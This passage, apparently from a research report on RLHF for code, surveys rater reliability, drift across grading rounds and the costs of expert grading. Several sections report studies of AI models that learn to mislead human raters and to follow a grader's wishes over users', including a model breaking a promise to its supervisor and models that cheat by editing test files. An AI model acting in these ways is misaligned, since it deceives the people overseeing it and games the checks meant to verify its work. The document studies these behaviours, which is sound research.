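Wen and colleagues used no human grades in training, so their case depends partly on how well the two easy tests they used instead imitated a rater. The tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as a second rater would have. Their results had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. Passing the full test suite had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts.

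But it used only the result of running the code. Raters in projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference also look at comments and style, so a reward model fitted to their choices would probably favour readable programs. Real RLHF might therefore not have produced the tangled code that made the raters in this experiment depend on their tests. It could still have taught the model to write tidy programs with hidden faults, which might mislead raters just as often.

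The experiment may more closely match training on weak tests, a common practice in 2026. Rewarding a model for passing such tests could make its errors harder for human reviewers to find, even without any human grades.

Repeated rounds could make the problem better or worse. If 35% of programs are correct and raters always accept 80% of the correct ones, the false positive rates above imply that incorrect programs would make up 41% of approved programs before training and 53% after it. A reward model fitted to the second batch would then learn from approvals that were mostly mistaken. But raters who learned from their mistakes could start writing harder tests. Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank over simulated rounds, but their simulated rater stayed equally reliable throughout. Wen and colleagues stopped after one round, so their data can't show which effect would be larger.

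The raters' skill matters too. Senior engineers might choose better tests than students do, though the professional developers in CodePrefBench also overlooked conditions stated in the task. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability. Their model was very weak by current standards. Today's models make few mistakes on short exercises, so the same effect would matter more in long changes to real projects, which take more than ten minutes to review.

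### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic. They mainly criticized the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long passages. In that half, raters' false positive rates had risen from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

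The critics found that neither reward model received the passage when it scored answers in training. The policy received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model in this position can learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models with full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%.

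When the critics cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. The critics showed that the training result was fragile, but they didn't repeat the human grading, so they didn't measure whether their corrected model misled people.

The programming half had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut short roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes). The limit could have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read. But the critics didn't retrain the code model, and they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

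In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. They also said the rewards were flawed on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check everything. This is a fair defence of the two-test reward, which the paper describes openly. It is a weaker defence of the cut-off problem descriptions, because the paper doesn't mention them and a company would normally want its model to see the whole task.

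The model trained on the full tests presumably had the same length limits, yet its programs were more often correct and misled raters much less. That comparison is better evidence on this point than either side's argument. The limits could still have enlarged the effect of the two-test reward, because passing easy tests may be much more achievable than a full solution when the model doesn't receive the whole problem. No one appears to have repeated the programming experiment with human raters and without the limits. The direction of the result is believable, but until someone does this, the 18-point increase is a poor forecast for a commercial project.

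### Do models learn what their grader wants?

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training for approval can also increase misleading output in ordinary prose. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's answers earned a perfect satisfaction score, a 48% increase. On questions testing political neutrality, its use of weasel words rose by about 9.8% and its use of empty rhetoric by 6.1%. These findings support the general pattern in Wen and colleagues' results, though the study has no equivalent of a program that fails its tests.

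A model can show this pattern without representing its grader, because training makes rewarded output more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested specifically whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Their grader is an automated scoring process, so the findings apply to human raters only by analogy.

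The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents might state that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, and another copy's documents the reverse. If each copy used the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The team also tested two other choices of style, and compared the grader's supposed preference with that of OpenAI's leadership and with the requirements of an invented European law.

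Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the results changed much less during training. The increase in siding with the grader was clearest on short Python tasks and weaker on longer exercises, where some comparisons showed no clear rise.

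Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The latest version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they stated that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

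To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The increase in both models suggests the method measures something real, though training on false documents could also have had side effects that the team didn't detect.

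The o3 results come from one training run of a model released in 2025, but newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

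Training on a wider range of tasks may strengthen the tendency. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that working out what the grader wants helps on many tasks, while a habit suited to one task helps only on that task. Coding tasks graded by programmers could become part of that range. If a policy learned to recognise when raters would judge its code, a team could no longer assume that the code its raters saw was typical of what users would get.

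## Records of grading projects that ran for many rounds

Wen and colleagues studied a single round of training, but AI companies have run grading projects that lasted for weeks or months. Four papers from 2022 to 2024 give partial records of such projects. The models they describe are long out of date, and their evidence is indirect, because the raters mostly judged general conversation and the companies reported results for whole pools of raters. Still, the records show that over a long project the paired responses get closer in quality, prompts get harder and new raters join. Any of these changes can be mistaken for a shift in the raters' standards.

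### The first assistants at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and they agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group that OpenAI hired from the same vendors, who took no screening test and contributed no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening didn't produce higher agreement.

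Most of the answers came from models that hadn't yet been through RLHF, so the project provides little evidence about successive rounds. The clearest change in standards was deliberate. Raters first marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. It also told raters to put helpfulness first when grading training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anyone comparing grades from the two stages could mistake the change in instructions for rater drift.

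Anthropic's project came closer to repeated rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers updated the models about once a week for roughly five weeks while raters talked to them. The final reward model, trained on grades from every stage of the project, correctly predicted 74% of raters' choices between answers from the original model, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from models trained with RLHF.

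This fall in accuracy probably wasn't caused by stale grades, since the reward model had seen grades from all three stages, though fewer from the last. Anthropic's explanation is that better answers are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if every pair had the same gap in quality, even a perfect reward model would predict only 74% of choices at a gap of 1.05 points and 67% at 0.71. Narrowing the gap by a third would account for the whole fall, even if the raters judged exactly as before.

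The raters may have changed too. Anthropic let the pool of raters change during the project and thought its quality had probably improved. In one test, the models' scores were closer together than in an earlier study. The researchers suggested that raters might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. But the researchers had also changed how the models generated answers, and they didn't measure rater drift separately.

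Collecting grades on newer models helped in a controlled comparison. Anthropic trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages of data collection, with all other settings the same. Raters clearly preferred the second model. Simulations had predicted that grades on newer models' answers would help more than extra grades on the original model's, and this result supports that prediction with human graders. But the conversations contained almost no code, and the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

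### Fourteen weeks of grades for Llama 2

The most detailed public record is in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected these grades in 14 weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model.

The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters and they worked faster with practice. More than half of the 1.4 million comparisons came from the final four weeks. Many of the later grades must therefore have come from raters who joined after the start, which makes it hard to tell whether a shift in the grades came from individual raters changing or from changes in who was grading.

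The prompts and answers that raters graded also changed. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones. Over the 14 weeks, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" verdicts fell. Meta plausibly attributes this to its models improving, which meant raters more often had to choose between two good answers. But raters who had become harder to impress would also have called fewer answers "significantly better", and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

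A growing share of near-ties is enough to make a reward model look less accurate. The table shows how often Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice, grouped by how strongly the rater preferred it. The two mixes of pairs are hypothetical.

| Rater's verdict on the chosen answer | Reward model accuracy | Share of an early batch | Share of a late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 40% | 10% |
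| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | | 70.2% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy drops by 8.5 points, more than the 7 points in Anthropic's record, even though the reward model is exactly as accurate as before on each kind of pair. A team that tracks accuracy over many rounds should therefore report it separately for each strength of preference.

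Agreement between raters also depends on how close in quality the two responses are. Meta had three raters compare Llama 2 with rival models on prompts that didn't include coding. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were evenly matched.

An earlier project on summarising text, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), shows the effect more directly. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a person's summary with one from a model that hadn't been through RLHF, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model. If each choice was equally common, kappa fell from about 0.6 to 0.3 simply because the comparison was harder. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other, so much of the disagreement could be resolved.

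Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers from a newer model. To limit this distribution shift, it collected grades on the latest version of Llama 2 before each new round of training. It also checked the policy's scores against a second reward model trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that the two were diverging. The Llama 2 record is good evidence that pairs became harder to judge, but whether the raters' standards drifted remains unknown.

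### Llama 3 and its code

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, collecting new comparisons in each. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the model still lagged. Raters also judged how the model used tools such as a search engine, starting with single requests, then moving to longer conversations and finally to tasks with several steps. If agreement had fallen over the rounds, the change in tasks would have been a likely cause. Meta also reviewed the grades and gave raters feedback, so it was deliberately adjusting their standards.

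Code made up 6.93% of the comparisons. The average coding answer was 463 tokens long, compared with 271 for general English, so raters had about 70% more text to check, and the task was more technical. To give raters better code to grade, Meta trained a separate version of the model on a trillion tokens, mostly code, and used this "code expert" in collecting human grades for later rounds. That would have changed the programs raters saw even if the main model had stayed the same.

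Meta relied on automatic methods for much of the remaining work on code. It noted that intensive human grading could in theory fix problems such as syntax errors and failed bug fixes, but that generated data was cheaper and not limited by the raters' expertise. It produced more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. About a million came from a process that ran each program against generated tests. Another 1.2 million covered skills such as explanation and documentation, which are harder to check by running the code. Meta used Llama 3 to check the quality of these examples by turning its explanation back into code and comparing the result with the original.

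Automatic graders can also apply the wrong standard. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score code for correctness and style, and at first kept only examples with full marks on both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

The published statistics on human comparisons combine all six rounds, so readers can't tell from them whether code became harder to grade or raters became stricter. Meta's rules for using the grades could also have hidden such changes. It trained reward models on the grades from every round, which works best if standards stay the same, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It also discarded pairs that raters considered close. If near-ties became more common, as they had for Llama 2, Meta would have discarded more of the raters' work each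 round, and the remaining data would have looked just as clear-cut as before.

### Human grades for code since 2025

Recent reports contain even less about grading over many rounds. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI grades used to train the latest models is also unknown. HelpSteer3-Preference is the best public source of programmers' grades, but NVIDIA collected it only once.

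Some teams now get new preference pairs without human graders. *CodeScaler* had a model write eight solutions to each problem during its training, then paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one. It discarded everything from the first 100 of 250 training steps and kept 52,574 pairs. The standard behind these pairs can't drift, because the tests don't change, but the reward model can still learn to reward good code that solves a different problem. To prevent this, *CodeScaler* added mismatched pairs of problems and solutions, equal to about 30% of the data.

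Researchers could in principle use Qwen's records of senior engineers at work, described earlier, to follow the same programmers across many versions of an assistant. *The Verification Horizon* counts it as a rejection when an engineer replies "no, revert it" or rewords the request, and as approval when the engineer moves straight on to a new requirement. The LLM judge that labels the replies also records whether the engineer's reaction was fair to the assistant.

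This method would bring its own kinds of drift. An engineer who comes to expect more from the assistant might restate requests more often, and one who gives up on it might quietly fix the code instead. A newer judge model could interpret identical replies differently. The Qwen Team's published experiment doesn't compare engineers' reactions over successive rounds, so it can't show how large these effects are.

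No public study appears to have followed the same programmers through successive rounds of RLHF, so there is no direct evidence about rater drift in this setting. The best substitutes are studies of people who judged other material more than once.

### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw graders' standards change within about an hour. They asked nine industry practitioners, all expert programmers, to test an early tool for building automatic graders. The sample task was to check a language model's lists of the people, places and other named things in 100 tweets. Participants marked lists as good or bad. A language model suggested criteria for the automatic graders, and participants typically removed some and added one or two of their own.

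Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, started with a rule that every item in a list must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most items were. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, while one twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues call this process criteria drift, and argue that people can't fully settle their criteria until they have seen the output.

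This change in standards is different from fatigue or carelessness, since people's standards may be better at the end than at the start. But in the proper-noun example, people lowered a standard to fit what the model could do. In RLHF, graders who did this would become more lenient about a fault because the policy kept producing it.

The result probably applies in part to programmers who grade code. The participants had the right skills, but they were judging lists and were free to change the criteria, whereas a company gives its raters written guidelines. Criteria drift seems most likely where those guidelines leave the most room for interpretation, such as on readability and whether a program does what the user had in mind. Drift should matter less when a program either returns the right number or doesn't. One participant suggested that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples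 before choosing criteria. Companies do something similar when they treat the first weeks of a contract as calibration and discard much of the data.

Repeating some items without telling the graders measures their consistency more exactly. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two people labelled passages, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. Each person unknowingly labelled 80 passages twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 passages (76%), and the other for 67 (84%).

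The first person changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests inconsistency without a trend. The second person's results were more worrying. In one group of recent papers, they called 5.6% of passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, though the rate was flat within each batch. On the repeated passages, they changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. But a rise of 4.4 percentage points would produce a net change of only three or four labels in 80, so a check of this size can easily miss a shift in standard that nearly doubles the rate of a rare complaint.

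The researchers had put the passages in random order, so the shift affected every group of papers about equally and did little harm to comparisons between groups. Likewise, if raters judge code from the old and new policies in the same week and in mixed order, becoming stricter lowers both scores. But if they judge one policy in March and the other in May, the change in strictness could be mistaken for a difference between the policies.

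Graders' preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Each student scored the answers one at a time on a five-point scale and, on another occasion, chose between them directly. The two methods produced the same preference from the same student only 60% of the time (weighted kappa 0.50), barely more often than two different students agreed when choosing directly (59%, kappa 0.40).

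Part of the inconsistency must come from the change of format, and part from the passage of time. Many mismatches were mild, since in 88% of cases the two preferences matched or at least one was "no preference". Redesigning the form between rounds of a grading project could change a large share of preferences even if the raters and the policy stayed the same.

METR's check on open-source maintainers is the closest measurement for professional programmers, but its estimate of the trend was too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The students at King's College graded code, but each regraded only one submission.

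### New raters, vendors and tools

OpenAI's data gives a rough idea of how much staff turnover lowers a reward model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose grades were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. If a company replaced a fifth of its raters with people who differed this much, accuracy across the whole pool would fall by about 0.6 points. If it replaced all of them, accuracy would fall by 2.8 points, less than half the fall that Anthropic saw as its answers improved.

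The estimate is probably too low for programmers. All of OpenAI's raters had passed the same test, followed the same instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Programmers hired from different companies may bring firmer and more varied habits. New staff may also miss different kinds of bugs, and testing how well the reward model predicts their choices wouldn't reveal this.

Changing vendors can matter more than replacing individual graders, because a vendor selects and trains its people as a group. While collecting human-written example answers for Llama 2, Meta noticed that data from different vendors led to models of markedly different quality. Those example answers were not grades, but raters' habits in HelpSteer3-Preference also differed between vendors. A project that switches vendors usually changes its recruits, training and supervisors at once, so researchers can't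 tell later which change mattered.

Revised guidelines are easier to handle because the team knows when they changed. The team can have raters grade a sample of old programs under both versions and count how many verdicts change. Without that sample, it has to either discard the old grades or train the reward model on grades from two standards.

Raters' use of AI tools is harder to date. Some projects, such as NVIDIA's, ban language models. The guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on a family of reward models, instead discussed the use of language models and web search. The team gave LLM judges the same guideline without the sentences on language models. It also replaced some weaker judges with newer models as they became available, which could change the standard much as hiring new staff does.

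An AI assistant can raise agreement between raters without making them more accurate. Suppose each rater judges 80% of programs correctly, with independent mistakes. Two raters then agree 68% of the time. Now suppose that half of all grades are copied from one language model that is also right 80% of the time. In a quarter of cases, both raters copy the same verdict, so overall agreement rises to 76%. If half the programs are correct, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The team might credit better training for the rise, even though its raters had begun to share mistakes. An update to the language model could then shift half the grades at once.

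### How a team could detect drift

The simplest way to check an individual rater is to have them grade old programs again. Suppose a rater regrades 100 programs and changes 20 verdicts. If ten go from accept to reject and ten the other way, the rater is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 17 go from accept to reject and three the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a rater with no trend would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

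Preference pairs need a different test, because a rater who becomes equally strict about both programs will still choose the same one. The team has to look for changes in what the rater rewards, for example by counting how often raters switch from the longer program to the shorter one when they judge a pair again. Repeats also work only if raters don't recognise them. Six of the 28 graders at King's College noticed their repeats, and a programmer who has spent half an hour finding a bug will probably remember it.

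Anchor items are a fixed set of programs that raters grade in every round, mixed in with new work. Examination boards similarly put scripts with agreed marks into an examiner's pile. Unlike repeats, anchors can test raters who weren't there for earlier rounds. The method suits exams especially well because thousands of candidates answer the same question. Programs for different prompts have less in common, so a coding project needs anchors that cover its main languages and types of task. It also has to replace some anchors each round, before raters learn the answers, while keeping enough old ones to link the rounds.

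When staff change, outgoing and incoming raters should grade some of the same programs during the same week. Differences between the two groups' grades then come from the raters, because both groups have seen identical code. Without this overlap, a company that changes vendors and policies together can't separate the effects of the two changes.

A statistical model can combine all these links. The simplest version comes from a family called Rasch models, which researchers also use to study exam marking:

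P(rater accepts program) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − s)))

Here q is the quality of the program and s is the severity of the rater. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the rater's severity in place of the second program's score. Giving each rater a separate s for each round accounts for changes in their standards.

The model depends only on the difference between program quality (q) and rater strictness (s), so its predictions would be the same if every program in round four were one point worse or every rater were one point stricter. Grading more programs can't distinguish these cases unless some programs appear in both round four and another round, which is why anchors are necessary.

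### A stricter pool or a worse model?

Suppose a pool of graders accepts 60% of the policy's new programs and 70% of the anchor programs in round one, but only 45% of the policy's new programs in round four. The pool's acceptance rate for the anchors in round four would help show whether the policy got worse or the graders got stricter.

If the pool still accepts 70% of the anchors in round four, its standard hasn't changed and the policy's programs are worse. If it accepts only 55%, the raters have become stricter, and the change can be measured in log odds, the natural logarithm of the share accepted divided by the share rejected. The anchors' log odds fall from 0.85 to 0.20, a drop of about 0.65. The new programs' log odds in round four are −0.20, which corresponds to 45% accepted. Adding back 0.65 gives 0.45, or 61% accepted by the standard of round one, so the policy is about as good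 as it was.

| Anchors accepted in round four | New programs accepted in round four | New programs accepted by the round-one standard | Likely explanation for the fall from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 45% | The policy got worse |
| 55% | 45% | 61% | The pool got stricter |
| 40% | 45% | 74% | The pool got much stricter while the policy improved |

The last row describes a team that could abandon a better model because its raters' standards had risen faster than its quality.

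The result depends on the number and choice of anchors. With 50 anchor verdicts in each round, a fall from 70% to 55% is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 200, it is about three. The calculation also assumes that programs within each set are of similar quality and that greater strictness affects every kind of program equally. If raters have become stricter about long comments, for example, but the anchors contain none, the anchor verdicts will not change.

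For Llama 2, Meta avoided part of the problem of drift by using both the new model and its predecessor to write answers for the next batch, so raters judged the two at the same time. A shift in standards since the previous month couldn't make the new model look worse overall, unless raters had turned against something it did more often than its predecessor. This comparison shows which model the current raters prefer, but anchors are still needed to find out whether their standards have changed.

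A team can't tell from old anchors that new code has become harder to judge, as it did for Wen and colleagues' raters. Anchors from before training would probably have given the same results before and after it, and the team might have concluded that its grades were still reliable. To catch this, a team has to add recent programs with known answers in every round and measure the false positive rate on those separately.

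## What expert grading costs and how the cost grows

Hiring three programmers through a vendor to compare two short programs costs an AI company roughly $50. The cost rises in proportion to the time each programmer needs, so a round of grading can cost a few million dollars for short functions and tens of millions for the long changes that coding agents now write. No company appears to have published what it spent on a round of grading by programmers, so any budget has to be estimated from timings in experiments, advertised pay and figures about vendors.

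### Adding up one round

Most of the cost is raters' time:

raters' pay = pairs × raters per pair × hours per rating × hourly pay

cost of the round = raters' pay + quality control + vendor's margin

Suppose a team wants three raters to judge each of 50,000 pairs. The developers in CodePrefBench took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair, and at that pace the 150,000 ratings would take 19,500 hours. At an illustrative $85 an hour, the raters would earn about $1.7 million. Working 30 hours a week each, 200 raters would finish in just over three weeks.

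Suppose the programs are longer. In OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, an AI assistant for raters that the next section covers, a code review took about 50 minutes. The same 50,000 pairs would then take 125,000 hours and cost $10.6 million in pay, and the same 200 raters would need almost 21 weeks. A team can choose the number of pairs and raters, but it has much less control over how long a careful programmer takes to read the code.

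Quality control adds little to the cost of grading unless the team discards ratings. If a second programmer rechecks one rating in ten, hours rise by 10%. If the team discards half its ratings, as happened with HelpSteer2, each usable rating costs twice as much.

Screening costs little compared with grading. In one listing, *Code-Data Eval Author*, Mercor, a vendor that supplies experts to AI companies, offered candidates $200 for completing a technical screen, a live code review and an interview, whether or not they got the job. If half the candidates passed, finding 200 raters would cost $80,000, or about 5% of the raters' pay in the cheaper round.

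### What programmers earn

The $85 rate is realistic for an experienced engineer but higher than most programmers are likely to see advertised. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) reports a median advertised rate for coding work of $60 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates from $35 to $140. The site collects listings from many vendors and may earn a commission when people sign up through its links. Advertised rates may not match what vendors pay. At $60 an hour, raters would earn $1.2 million for the round of short programs.

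Programmers earn only a little more than other people who train AI models. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across all kinds of work, based on 3,262 advertised rates.

The choice of vendor makes a bigger difference. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, median pay for software and IT roles ranges from $30 an hour at Rise Data Labs to $110 at IXO. The short round would cost about $0.6 million in pay at the lower rate and $2.1 million at the higher one. Some of that gap must reflect the graders' seniority and country, so a team that picked the cheapest vendor wouldn't be buying the same work.

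Job listings tend to offer more for harder work. DataAnnotation's *Coding as Flexible Work* offers at least $40 an hour for coding projects such as checking Python for errors. Mercor's *Software Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)* offers $85, and its *Software Engineer (Codebase Deep Reasoning & Evaluation)* offers $85 to $125 to engineers who can assess how AI systems reason about large codebases. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI* lists up to $100 for checking coding agents' changes for missed edge cases and weak tests. If later rounds need more senior people, hourly pay will rise along with the number of hours.

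AI companies also hire raters directly. Cohere's *AI Data Trainer, Code Evaluation* (2025) offered 40 Canadian dollars (roughly US$29) an hour, about half the median that vendors advertised in late 2026.

Averages over all professions are a poor substitute for these figures. The Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports Mercor's claim that its experts average $86 an hour. That is close to the rate in the worked example, but it covers linguists, lawyers and bankers as well as programmers. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 for AI trainers in general, based on job board data. The same page gives $25 to $53 for work that includes checking code at the level of a junior developer, and $75 to $200 for experts, including senior engineers. Mercor uses the page to recruit, so it has a reason to make the top rates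 look attainable.

### What the AI company pays

Vendors charge more than raters receive. Sacra's *Mercor*, an analyst's profile of one vendor, estimates that contractors get 60 to 70% of what customers pay. If the share is two thirds, a programmer who earns $85 an hour costs the AI company $127.50. The round of short programs then costs $2.5 million instead of $1.7 million, and the round with 50-minute ratings costs $15.9 million. These shares are averages for all of Mercor, and a large coding contract could have different terms.

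The vendor's share may also be growing. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information, puts Mercor's gross margin at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If contractors were the only direct cost and their pay stayed at $85 an hour, a 56% margin would mean charging $193 an hour. But Mercor expects some of the increase to come from changes in what it sells, so its forecast doesn't imply that grading will cost that much.

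A company that hires its own raters avoids the margin but has to recruit and supervise them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, and one founder told them that labs had recently brought much more of this work in-house. Doing so also lets labs keep their training priorities secret and use their own staff's expertise.

### When the work takes a person a day

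AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No public study appears to have timed programmers grading work of that size. Grading may take less than a day, because reading code is usually quicker than writing it, but a rater comparing a pair has to read two attempts, and each may change many files.

The table assumes four hours per rating for this kind of work. Every column assumes 50,000 pairs, three raters per pair, pay of $85 an hour and 200 raters working 30 hours a week.

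| | 7.8 minutes per rating | 50 minutes per rating | 4 hours per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of grading | 19,500 | 125,000 | 600,000 |
| Raters' pay | $1.7 million | $10.6 million | $51 million |
| Company's bill, if raters get two thirds | $2.5 million | $15.9 million | $76.5 million |
| Time needed | 3.3 weeks | 21 weeks | 100 weeks |

A team would grade fewer pairs rather than run a round that took two years. The budget for the short round would pay for 4,875 ratings at four hours each, enough for three raters to grade each of 1,625 pairs. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may not apply to code, but it suggests that 1,625 pairs could be too few to train a useful reward model.

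With one rater per pair, the same budget would cover 4,875 pairs. By the earlier arithmetic on noise, single grades are the better choice when pairs are cheap to prepare. A pair of day-long attempts isn't cheap to prepare, because someone has to set up a working project and run the agent twice, but four hours of a programmer's time costs $510 at the vendor's price. Single grades remain the better choice unless preparation costs well over $510.

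Grading also costs more when code becomes harder to judge. If the time per grade doubles between two rounds and the hourly rate stays the same, each grade costs twice as much. If the raters' error rate also rises from 15% to 25%, the team needs about twice as many grades to learn the same amount. Together, the two changes multiply the cost by almost four.

### What a team pays for again

Grading is the main recurring cost, because the model's programs change after every round and experts have to grade the new ones. Supervision is also a recurring cost, as is calibration whenever new raters join.

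A team can reuse its guidelines, grading website, prompts and any test suites in later rounds, and raters who stay don't need screening again. These savings are small next to the cost of reading code, so four rounds cost nearly four times as much as one. At the vendor's price, four rounds cost about $10 million if each rating takes 7.8 minutes and $64 million if each takes 50 minutes.

When a task can be checked automatically, a programmer writes the task and a way of scoring it, such as a set of tests, and the policy can then attempt it any number of times without further human grading. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A task sold exclusively to one lab costs four to five times as much as one the seller can also offer to other labs.

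At the vendor's price, rating a pair three times costs about $50 if each rating takes 7.8 minutes and about $320 if each takes 50 minutes. A $1,000 task costs as much as 20 of the short pairs or three of the long ones. A reward model learns very little from three pairs, while the tests in a sound task can score thousands of attempts in this round and the next. This difference helps explain why tests have become the main source of reward for code.

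A team that uses automatic checks has to keep buying harder tasks as its policy improves, much as it has to keep buying new grades. Models learn nothing from a task they always fail or always pass, and one interviewee suggested retiring a task once the policy solves it in about 70% of attempts. Buyers also want evidence that a hard task is possible, such as another person solving it without help, which takes more expert hours. And tasks need many revisions to stop models from getting a high score without doing the work.

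A simulated copy of a piece of software stays useful longer than a single task because it can support hundreds of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that website replicas cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. These prices matter less for code than for office work because coding tasks usually rely on existing repositories, which are cheaper to set up.

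None of these purchases replaces judgement about readability or intent. A researcher at a neolab (a newer, smaller AI lab) told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering decisions than others. A company that wants the policy to learn that difference still needs programmers' opinions, though it might collect them once, as a rubric, instead of in every round.

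### Waiting for grades

Lambert says a small contract lasts about six weeks and costs about $500,000. At $127.50 an hour, that buys about 3,900 hours of grading. If three raters judge every pair, this is enough for about 10,000 pairs at 7.8 minutes per judgment, or 1,600 at 50 minutes. Fewer pairs would be usable because teams discard much of the early data.

A team has to book coding raters weeks before grading starts, and vendors can add to the wait. Lambert writes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and that some have delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

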